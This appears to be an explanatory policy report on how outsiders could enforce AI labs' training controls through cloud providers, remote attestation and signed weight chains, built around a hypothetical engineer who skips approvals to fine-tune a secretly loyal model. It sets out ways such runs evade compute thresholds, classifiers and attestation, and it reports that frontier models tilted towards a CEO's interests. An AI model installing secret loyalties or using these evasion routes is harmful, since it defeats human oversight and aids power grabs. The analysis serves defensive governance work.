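# Enforcing AI lab training controls through compute providers and hardware attestation

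## Training controls, lab leadership and remote attestation

A training control is a rule on how an AI lab may train its models, together with the technical step that enforces it. For example, a control might limit which data staff can use, or stop a job from starting until somebody approves it. Controls matter a great deal in post-training, where labs shape much of a model's behaviour. Post-training covers everything after the first large training run, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. Labs mostly write these rules themselves and enforce them on their own systems. Several proposals would move enforcement outside the lab, to the company that runs the data centre, the maker of the chips, or an independent party that keeps keys or records.

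Suppose a lab requires two people from different teams to approve any change to a model's training goals. The software that starts training jobs checks for both approvals and won't allocate processors without them. The chief executive tells an engineer to skip the step because a launch is close, one approver is on a plane, and the change is small. The job system needs an administrator, and this engineer is one, so she has several ways to comply. She can switch the check off for an hour, create a second approver account and use it to approve the change, or start the job on a research cluster that never had the check installed. Her own team runs the server that logs all this. If she refuses, the chief executive can ask another engineer.

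None of this requires hacking. The control would probably stop a junior researcher acting alone, or an outsider with a stolen password. Against lab leadership, meaning the executives who can direct a lab's staff, budget and systems, it is only as strong as the staff's willingness to refuse. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) makes the same point about security controls in general: senior leaders often have the authority to override them, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows. It cites Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. The paper ranks hostile states as likelier attackers than insiders, and also identifies junior engineers with hands-on access as a concern, but a lab can at least use its own controls against both groups.

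### Secret loyalties and the case for binding executives

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why this might matter well beyond one lab. It studies how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, and its central concern about AI labs is secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately given it an undisclosed tendency to serve a particular person or organisation. The term doesn't cover a model that openly takes orders from the chief executive, or one that picked up a political slant by accident from its training data.

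The argument is that an executive who wanted to corrupt a model today would need skilled people to do the work, and any of them might object or talk. For this reason, Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to install a secret loyalty in a prominent system undetected. Once AI systems do the research, though, those people are no longer needed. A chief executive could direct an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, that generation could do the same to its successors, and later generations might eventually run inside a government or an army. Since April 2025, labs have handed a good deal of their coding, and increasingly the development of new models, to AI.

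Some evidence suggests that AI workers can't be counted on to supply the missing refusals. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models and found that their place in a reporting line tilted them towards the chief executive's personal interests, even without an instruction to favour those interests. This is far less serious than helping with a coup, but an independent check would not behave this way.

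Auditors should inspect the finished model, but they may not find much. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish a basic backdoor, where a trigger phrase sets off a fixed bad behaviour, from a sophisticated secret loyalty, where the model works out how to advance its principal's interests across many situations. They consider the first already feasible and the second plausible in the near future, and they doubt that testing only a model's answers would reliably catch either. Forethought adds that auditors may have weaker AI tools than the lab they are auditing. These difficulties are much of the reason to monitor the training process, where an attacker has to do something specific at a specific time.

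Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives". Its suggestions include splitting the development process between teams, having several people review all the code, and restricting access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Forethought concedes that a leader could remove these measures on the way to seizing power, but argues that removal would be difficult and conspicuous if the measures were well established and had little overhead. It adds that many would-be abusers are opportunists who might never start unless an easy chance arose, and that a leader can't remove some measures alone, such as government oversight.

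The first two replies seem right for an impatient or half-hearted executive, but they do little about a determined one. That leaves the third, which requires someone outside the lab to have real power over its training. The drawback is that an executive who can't override a control also can't override it when it has broken and is blocking an urgent safety fix.

### Where an outsider could stand

The most familiar candidate for enforcing training controls is the compute provider, the company that runs the data centre where a lab trains its models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms. Two of the most ready are already in use at cloud companies, which record chip-hours, processor types and power draw for billing, and suspend customers who break their terms. But these records are coarse, and a fine-tuning job would produce the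 same bill whether it had two approvals or none. Relying on the provider also assumes that it is a separate company with separate interests, when it may be the lab itself or a large shareholder in it.

Chips could also enforce the controls. Circuitry on a chip can report which software has been loaded, or require a licence that must be renewed periodically. Under one scheme that Ansari describes, a processor whose licence lapses drops to 1% of its normal performance. The advantage is that the lab's executives cannot give orders to the chip maker's engineers. However, Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering of computation, and that it would take about four more years for enough machines to have it.

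The remaining option is for someone independent of the lab to hold either a cryptographic key that a training run needs or the run's logs. The key could be under a threshold scheme, in which an action needs a set number of key holders, such as five of nine. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype or settled who picks the holders and what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

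Record-keeping by outside parties has got a little further. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working platform that runs a customer's training job itself, observes it, and signs a record of the inputs and outputs. To keep the record reliable, the platform does not let customers run their own code during training and accepts only workflows that its operator has approved in advance. So far these workflows cover small classification and regression models, which are far from what a frontier lab trains. The paper presents the platform as a proof of concept.

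### Preventing, detecting and proving

These arrangements do different jobs, and people who discuss them often run the jobs together. Go back to the engineer and her missing approvals.

Prevention means that the job doesn't start. Detection means that somebody outside the lab learns, perhaps the next morning, that a job ran without approvals. Proof means that, when asked a year later, the lab either demonstrates which program, data and approvals produced a given model or fails to. Ansari sorts mechanisms in nearly the same way, into enforcement, monitoring and verification. *Beyond Training* (2026), a similar survey of controls on models in use, distinguishes the last two by what a regulator gets from them: the regulator learns what happened through monitoring and confirms through verification that the monitoring report is true.

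Detecting an unapproved training run helps little unless somebody is ready to act on it, and by morning the new model may exist in several copies. Proof that a lab followed its training controls constrains the lab only if someone insists on seeing it, but that demand can serve as a late form of prevention. If a defence ministry refuses to install any model without a complete training record, a lab's chief executive can still skip the approvals but can't sell the resulting model to the ministry.

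Hardware-based prevention is the least mature option, although prevention sounds best. Most of the measures Ansari found ready to deploy are either external monitoring or administrative measures such as contracts, licences, export rules and inspections. For hardware, he argues for a tamper-evident standard, under which interference leaves a trace even if nothing can stop it, and compares this to nuclear inspection. A trace may be enough to deter a lab executive with a career and a company to lose, but it would be little help if the model were about to help its owner take over the state.

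### How remote attestation works

Most of the technical proposals rest on a few building blocks.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or program. Changing one character of a hundred-gigabyte file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Forethought suggests taking a hash of a model's weights as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places, so that any later swap or edit can be detected. Hashing is much less useful during training because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change constantly, so there is no stable fingerprint to compare against. Even after training, a hash only identifies the weights and can't show whether the lab trained them towards the right goal.

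A digital signature shows who vouched for something. Only the signer's private key, which stays secret, can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In the running example, each approver could sign a hash of the exact training configuration. If the engineer then altered the configuration, neither signature would match.

But some program has to check those signatures, and it runs on a machine where the engineer is an administrator, so she can delete the check. The standard answer is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from whoever operates the machine. Phones use them to guard fingerprints and encryption keys, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*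 describes the main mechanism, in which the processor encrypts the program's data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. Even someone with full control of the operating system shouldn't be able to read or alter what is inside.

Isolation alone doesn't help a person in another building, who can't tell whether the right program is in there. For that there is remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what software somebody loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, lay out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The machine under examination is the attester. The verifier checks its report, and a relying party acts on the result. With a trusted execution environment the exchange goes like this:

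1. **Measurement at launch.** Before the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code and settings. On many machines this happens in layers, each piece of software measuring the next before handing over. The bottom layer has nothing beneath it to measure it. This is the root of trust: a key and some circuitry, fixed by the chip maker, that everyone else has to take on the maker's word.
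2. **A fresh challenge.** The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce. Without this the engineer could restore the honest program, collect a good report, and replay it next week.
3. **The signed report.** The hardware puts the measurement and the nonce into a report and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. A certificate from the maker confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device.
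4. **Comparison with an approved value.** *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces this to three checks: the signature traces back to the chip maker, the nonce is the fresh one, and the measurement matches a value on a list the verifier already trusts.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* concludes that if all three checks pass, the verifier has evidence that the machine launched the approved software inside a genuine trusted execution environment.

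Attestation by itself only proves which software is running. It can prevent violations if something the lab needs depends on a good report. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model to customers and releases the decryption key only to devices that pass attestation. In a lab, an outsider could hold the key to the encrypted weights and release it only to the approved training program, which requires two valid signatures before it does anything. If the engineer deleted that check, the program's measurement would change and the key would not be released, so she could not carry out the chief executive's order.

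This scheme can fail in several ways. If the lab kept an unencrypted copy of the weights, the engineer can train that copy on an ordinary machine. The architecture lets one organisation fill several roles, so the lab may also run the verifier, in which case the chief executive can order a change to the list of approved values. The measurement covers only what was loaded at launch, so a program that reads its training data from a folder gives the same measurement whatever the folder contains, unless its designers make it check the data and the goals as well. Attestation can confirm that two keys were used to sign, but not that two people decided independently.

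Physical access is a harder problem. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who possesses a device can attack it in ways that a remote party can't, so an owner may trust machines on its own premises and distrust everyone else's. The reverse holds for a training control, because an outsider has most reason to doubt the machine on the lab's premises. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly found vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, an earlier trusted execution environment.

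### What to ask of any arrangement

Whether a control would survive the chief executive's order depends less on the cryptography than on some plain facts about who stands where.

- **Who owns the machine?** The owner can usually open the case, replace the parts or buy other machines. If the lab rents, the question moves to the provider, and to who owns the provider.
- **Who holds the keys?** There are several: the key inside the chip, the one that unlocks the weights, the approvers' signing keys, and whichever key authorises changes to the approved list. A single careless answer can undo the rest.
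- **Who can give orders to the people involved?** A key holder on the lab's payroll is in much the same position as the engineer. An outside firm may be too, if the lab is its largest customer. Governments can also give orders, and not always in the direction the control's designers had in mind.
- **What does a missing record look like?** An append-only log, to which people can add entries but from which they can't quietly remove any, protects only the runs that enter it. If a provider bills for 10,000 chip-hours and the attested records account for 9,000, somebody can ask about the difference. A run on a machine that nobody listed leaves no gap to ask about.

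## A small fine-tuning run that compute oversight would miss

Governments have mostly tried to oversee AI training by measuring how much computation it uses, but the unapproved job in the running example could use very little.

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. For a standard large language model, a good approximation of training compute is

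C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, or individual weights, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, which adds another 4. The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), as one way for developers to estimate their compute under the EU's AI Act.

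Suppose the lab's model has 70 billion parameters and the engineer fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, perhaps 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The AI Act's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 million times the compute of this fine-tuning run. Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip would finish the run in just under three hours. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 2.4 million chip-hours in a day, so the run would use roughly 1/800,000 of the day's capacity. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, at which the run would cost less than ten dollars.

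This is a rough figure. A 70-billion-parameter model doesn't fit in the memory of one H100, so the lab would more likely use sixteen chips for eleven minutes. Reinforcement learning would take longer, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them and because the chips run less efficiently. The lab's model may also be much bigger, but fine-tuning even a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the threshold.

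Researchers have installed narrow loyalties in test models by fine-tuning. A sophisticated loyalty in a frontier model might take far more training than this example allows, but a job a thousand times larger would still be only 1/2,400 of the threshold.

### What compute thresholds were meant to catch

Legislators adopted compute thresholds to identify the most capable models. Training compute predicts capability fairly well, developers can estimate it before they start, and few companies can afford very large runs. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

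Fine-tuning can change a model's goals without changing its abilities. A model that has learned to favour the chief executive may write the same code and get the same test scores as before. It gained its abilities in the original training, and the small fine-tuning run only redirects them. So a compute threshold can work well for its intended purpose and still be nearly useless for catching this kind of change.

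Even careful reporting wouldn't reveal the engineer's job, because the European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%. For a model at the threshold, that margin is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 700,000 times the compute used for the entire job. As Ansari points out, the figures are also self-reported, and neither the EU nor the US set up an independent technical way to check them.

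The best-known criticisms of thresholds concern a different problem. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identify four ways for a developer to end up with a more capable model than its counted compute would suggest:

- Fine-tune a model that sits below the threshold, if the law doesn't add the two amounts together. The American order left this unclear, while the AI Act counts cumulative compute.
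- Reuse an earlier model, for example by distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs. They recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold.
- Expand an existing model into a larger one, which they estimate saves 20–76% of the compute.
- Spend more on inference, meaning running the model after training. Increasing this by a factor of 100 to 1,000 can usually replace about a hundredfold of training compute.

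One proposal is for American regulators to count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the compute used in the original training. The threshold is based on a 2% fall in the model's prediction error, treated as the smallest reliable sign of a gain in capability. Under the scaling law used in the proposal, that fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%. The proposal deliberately exempts smaller jobs. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute of the first large run, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

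That seems sensible if the worry is disguised retraining. But Pistillo and Villalobos use new capabilities as their threshold, so the engineer's fine-tuning run would still be exempt even if a regulator closed all four loopholes.

The EU's rule for modified models is even looser. Under the 2025 guidelines, another company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this fallback should apply only in exceptional circumstances.

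The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original lab. The European Commission treats everything a lab does to a model after the start of the large first run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the lab's own fine-tuning never legally creates a new model, however large the job. The lab must still keep its documentation up to date and, for the most capable models, assess risks throughout the lifecycle. Concealing a change to a model's goals could well breach these duties, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. But the lab writes the documentation, and the EU's AI Office sees the technical file only on request.

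The table compares the engineer's job with these limits. The two percentage limits are based on an assumed initial training run of 15 trillion tokens for the lab's 70-billion-parameter model, which would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3 |
| Fine-tuning a trillion parameters on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 420 |
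| 15% limit proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos | 9.5 × 10²³ | 660,000 |
| EU one-third limit for outside modifiers | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million |
| One day of a 100,000-chip cluster | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million |
| EU threshold for high-impact capabilities | 10²⁵ | 7 million |

### A small job among the experiments

An outsider would struggle to notice three unusual chip-hours because the lab's machines do a great deal besides train the next flagship model.

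Denain and Wu estimate how much of each company's research and development (R&D) compute spending went on final training runs, the runs that produced released models. For OpenAI in 2024 the share was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market listings revealed their spending. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models never released. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies. They are of money rather than FLOP, but money is the better measure here because companies rent chips by the hour whether or not the chips are busy.

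Serving customers takes up another large share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year roughly evenly between R&D and inference. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI relies on press reports of $4.1 billion spent on training, which it interprets as all R&D compute, and infers another $2.7 billion for inference.

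If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held at the end of 2025, about 19 million chip-hours a day were going to R&D other than final training runs. The engineer's job would be about one six-millionth of that, and it wouldn't look unusual, because a researcher testing a new batch of training data might run a job of the same size on the same chips. Comparing a lab's job logs with its billed chip-hours would expose the engineer only if the two normally agreed to within a few chip-hours. Budgets have also kept growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day.

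EU rules exclude much of this activity from a model's compute total. The European Commission says developers need not count exploratory research that improves a model only through what staff learn from it, which is reasonable when the purpose is to estimate the model's capability. If the engineer's job changes the weights of a released model, its compute counts, but someone first has to know that the job wasn't just another experiment.

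Anthropic has begun to publish how it uses compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for labs to report. The company estimated that, during one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute and AI-driven R&D about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Percentages like these can't reveal a single small fine-tuning run. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. They might be more likely to detect such a run, though their access presumably depends on the company continuing to grant it.

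### Approving the weights instead of the run

Checking the deployed model may work better than searching for the small run. A lab could deploy a model only if a chain of approved training steps led from the base model, the product of the first large run, to the exact weights in use. For each step, the lab would record the approvers' signatures and hashes of the starting weights, the training program, the data, the settings that define the goal, and the resulting weights. Each step would have to start from the weights that the previous one produced, and the final hash would have to match the deployed model.

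Suppose the approved chain ends in weights with hash B, and the engineer's job turns them into weights with hash C. Even the smallest change to the weights gives a new hash, so detection no longer depends on how much compute the job used. If a verifier finds C on the servers but no approved step that ends in C, somebody has changed the model outside the rules. The lab's experiments also no longer complicate detection, because the lab can run any number of them without recording them, provided that nothing they produce goes into a deployed model.

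The chain removes the size problem when someone checks the weights, but quite a lot has to be in place first.

The records must also be true, and matching hashes don't guarantee that. The engineer could run her job and then enter C as the output of the approved step. Someone outside the lab therefore has to witness each step or be able to check it afterwards. The signed records in *AIBoMGen* provide this witnessing for small models, but Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the mechanisms he reviews.

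Someone also has to check the weights actually in use. A defence ministry that receives a copy can compute the hash itself, but a customer who reaches the model over the internet sees only its answers. The lab could show B to the verifier while serving C to everyone else, and ruling this out would require attestation on the machines that run the model. Hashes can also differ for innocent reasons, since labs often compress a model's weights before serving it or merge several sets of weights into one. Each such operation would need its own entry in the chain.

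The chain has to cover other models that shaped the deployed one, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and models that write training data. The EU's compute count omits the training of reward models and of the older models used in distillation, but an approved chain would have to include it because these models influence the goals the new model learns.

"Deployed" also needs a broad definition. In Forethought's scenario, the dangerous models may be used only inside the lab, to build their successors. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A lab could argue that a model used purely for research meets neither condition.

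Small amounts of data are also hard to find inside an approved step. Ten million tokens are less than a millionth of a 15-trillion-token dataset, and the approvers' signatures are valid even if they never read those tokens. Searching the dataset is still easier than searching the lab's experiments, because reviewers have a fixed set of files and the names of the people who approved them. If someone has kept the data, reviewers can also search it again a year later with better tools.

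Finally, the rule works only where someone will refuse weights that lack proof of approval. If the chief executive wants the altered model for private use, he or she can run it on the lab's own machines without anyone outside the lab having to accept it.

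## Cloud providers as overseers of training

An outside compute provider can switch off the machines that a lab rents from it, and the lab's chief executive has no authority over the provider's staff. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) builds on this fact to propose that compute providers act as regulatory intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding. Only a handful of providers can host a frontier training run, so a regulator would have few companies to deal with, and those companies already hold a lot of data about their customers.

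Heim and colleagues wrote their proposal with government rules in mind, mostly those for very large training runs. A lab's own training controls are more detailed and apply to much smaller jobs, so only part of the proposal carries over.

### Identity checks for large customers

The idea grew out of an earlier paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). The paper addresses a gap in American export controls that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips over the internet even when they couldn't buy them. It proposes a remedy borrowed from banking law, which requires banks to find out who their customers are.

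Under the scheme, a provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the nationalities and home addresses of the people who ultimately own or control it. The customer would also say in broad terms what the compute was for. The provider would then keep a running count of the customer's chip-hours, perhaps with warnings at 50% and 80% of a compute threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without passing the checks. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the compute used for GPT-4, which by their figure cost $50 million to train.

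The engineer with the missing approvals would easily pass these checks, which are meant to catch customers who lie about who they are. She really does work for the lab, the account is the lab's, and the chief executive has told her to go ahead.

Customer checks could help if the chief executive rented chips through a shell company to keep a job out of the lab's records, since the provider would have to ask who controlled the company. But the checks begin at tens of millions of dollars of compute, and the engineer's job costs less than ten dollars. A threshold low enough to catch it would require providers to investigate nearly everyone who rents a chip, which Egan and Heim want to avoid.

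Banking also suggests how such a scheme might go wrong. American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

### The four roles of a provider

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules.

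**Security** is the role providers already take most seriously. They guard the building, update the firmware and keep customers' systems apart. Heim and colleagues think this is adequate against opportunistic attackers but not against state hackers. But each customer decides what its own users may do, so better data centre security wouldn't remove the access of an engineer whom the lab has made an administrator.

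**Record keeping** is more useful because the provider holds the records, so the lab's chief executive can't have them edited the way he or she could the lab's own job log. Nobody would find three unusual chip-hours by reading through the provider's records, but the records could confirm a tip. If an employee reported that an unapproved job had run on particular machines last Tuesday night, the provider might be able to confirm that those machines were busy.

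**Verification** means checking a customer's claims. Providers can probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use of a finished model, and estimate the compute that each consumed. Heim and colleagues say that providers can't currently confirm which dataset or code went into a run without looking at customers' code or data, which their contracts generally forbid. Most training controls are about these details. Confidential computing may eventually allow a lab to prove them without exposing everything else.

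**Enforcement** means refusing or withdrawing compute. In one of their examples, a provider makes a developer prove that it has notified the government of a large training run before giving it the chips. A lab could ask its provider to enforce the lab's own rules in a similar way, by starting a training job only after checking two signatures against a list of approvers that the provider keeps. The engineer's administrator rights wouldn't extend to the provider's systems, so she couldn't turn this check off.

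Having a provider check each job seems the most promising use of a provider, but it would change how labs rent machines. Customers reserve machines for days or months at a time and decide what to run on them. To check each job, the provider would have to take over the scheduling, and researchers who start hundreds of small experiments a day would notice the delay. The lab could exempt experiments from the checks, but then an engineer could avoid a check by calling her job an experiment.

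### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues used providers' privacy policies, other public material, and conversations with the companies, including six interviews, to work out what information providers collect. The table compares this with the engineer's job.

| Data | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it might show about the engineer's job |
|---|---|---|---|
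| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Often | The lab's account was in use |
| Chip type, number of chips, hours, network layout | Yes | Hardly at all | At most, sixteen chips for eleven minutes |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Usually | Yes, at some cost in speed | A short burst of heavy work |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | Usually | To some extent | Possibly, a large file leaving |
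| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Sometimes | Yes, at some cost in speed | The job was probably training |
| Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable | The examples and the goal |

If the lab has reserved the machines for months, the bill shows only the reservation. The provider must then use power, network traffic and chip activity to tell whether anything ran.

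A large training run needs thousands of chips that can exchange data quickly, so a customer who orders that many with fast connections between them is probably planning one. The network layout also shows which machines could have worked on the same job.

Researchers have tried to identify jobs automatically from data like these. The MIT Supercloud Dataset contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on it distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Researchers working on other kinds of high-performance computing reached similar accuracy, sometimes using only power draw.

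Accuracy would probably be below 95% in a real data centre. The researchers used few hardware configurations. They also ran most of the jobs themselves, so the software and datasets were probably more uniform than those of real customers. Even at 95%, a provider that classified 10,000 jobs a day would get 500 wrong. Heim and colleagues suggest that this may be too many if each mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

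A bigger gap, as Ansari points out, is that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. A customer could use unusual number formats, add misleading network traffic or choose a deliberately inefficient algorithm. Heim and colleagues argue that the lost efficiency may make this too expensive for a run costing tens of millions of dollars. That argument fails for small jobs, because the engineer's job would still cost less than a hundred dollars if a disguise made it ten times slower.

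Someone misusing a lab's machines to train a model probably wouldn't bother to disguise the run as another kind of workload, because the machines are supposed to be training models. Two fine-tuning runs might start from the same weights and use the same program and number of tokens, while one teaches the model to refuse to help with fraud and the other teaches it to favour the chief executive. The chips multiply matrices of the same sizes in the same order, so both runs take about the same time, draw about the same power and send about the same amount of data between machines. They differ in the numbers inside the matrices, which the provider doesn't see, so even a perfect workload classifier would label both simply as fine-tuning.

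Recognising training is useful where the rules allow none. Egan and Heim suggest that providers watch for customers whose usage doesn't match their stated purpose, such as those training on machines rented to run finished models. A lab could declare that certain clusters only serve customers, and ask its provider to report any training there. That would leave the engineer fewer places to run her job. It would work best if all the lab's other clusters had the approval check, and if the provider's classifier could detect a job that lasts eleven minutes. Heim and colleagues claim that such detection is feasible for large-scale workloads, but don't claim this for smaller ones.

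### The American attempt to make this law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, made parts of the scheme government policy. It required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with fast networking and a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It also sought to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models above its compute threshold.

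In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the cloud provisions into effect. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whether or not the customer did any AI work. This requirement came from an order President Trump issued in 2021 to combat hacking. A federal advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised such broad checks as ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and a handicap for American cloud companies.

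American labs that rented from American providers were outside these checks and reported their own large training runs. The government could make a provider restrict access only where foreign customers had shown a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious hacking. These limits existed partly because the emergency economic powers behind the cloud provisions apply to dealings with foreigners, while the Defense Production Act, which the order used for domestic companies, lets the government demand information but doesn't establish continuing oversight. Heim and colleagues therefore called for new legislation that would cover domestic developers and let the government halt training runs through providers.

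Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. Ansari regards the order as a precedent and writes that it "imposed" identity checks on cloud companies, but those checks depended on the proposed rule. The revocation left the separate 2021 order in place as a basis for identity checks. In April 2026, Ansari still rated such checks as a near-term measure rather than one ready for use. Order 14110 never required American providers to check an American lab's training, and as of late 2026 its reporting duties for foreign customers are no longer in force.

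### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Without a legal duty, enforcement depends on what a provider will do under its own contract. A 2025 case gives some idea of this, although it concerned surveillance rather than AI training.

Unit 8200, an intelligence arm of the Israeli military, reportedly began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in 2022 (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*). Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. After employees and the public raised concerns, the company reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology, with help from an outside firm. In May 2025 it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence of a breach of its terms, but that it couldn't see how customers used its software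 on their own servers (Microsoft, 2025).

On 6 August the *Guardian* published a detailed account of the stored calls. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for the unit. The announcement came seven weeks after the article and roughly three years after the programme reportedly began.

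Microsoft's investigators read the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence of storage use in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s account. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from obtaining. Many of the company's records had presumably existed in May as well, but by August Microsoft had been told what to look for.

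This suggests that a provider is better placed to confirm an accusation than to make one. If that's right, its value as an overseer depends heavily on people inside the lab being willing to talk to it. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, describes a new channel through which the company's employees can anonymously report misuse of its technology. A provider overseeing a lab's training would need a similar channel for the lab's staff, and would need to respond faster, because the engineer's altered model could be in use the same afternoon.

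Microsoft also acted after most of the data had apparently gone. Sources cited in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said the unit held as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in the Netherlands and moved them out of the country in early August, within days of the article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. Berger quotes Israeli military officials as saying they had backed up the data and the cut-off did no operational damage, though they had an interest in saying so. Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged, and The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company promised stronger reviews before signing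 national security contracts.

### Suspending a lab's account

A model is much easier to move than an archive of phone calls. At two bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example takes up 140 gigabytes, about 1/57,000 of the reported archive. The engineer could copy it to another provider in under two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, then run it there on a few chips.

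A lab can't move all its work to another provider as easily as it can move a single model. Egan and Heim point out that customers who need thousands of chips have to request them well in advance and usually negotiate with a sales team. A lab that lost its main provider might have to stop serving customers and abandon training runs for months. Suspension could therefore ruin the company without stopping the model that prompted it. It would work mainly as a threat to executives who want the business to survive.

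A cloud provider's threat to cut off a lab is credible only if the provider seems willing to carry it out. Cutting off a whole lab over a missing signature would hurt millions of users who did nothing wrong, and the provider would lose one of its largest customers. A lab executive could reasonably guess that the provider wouldn't do it.

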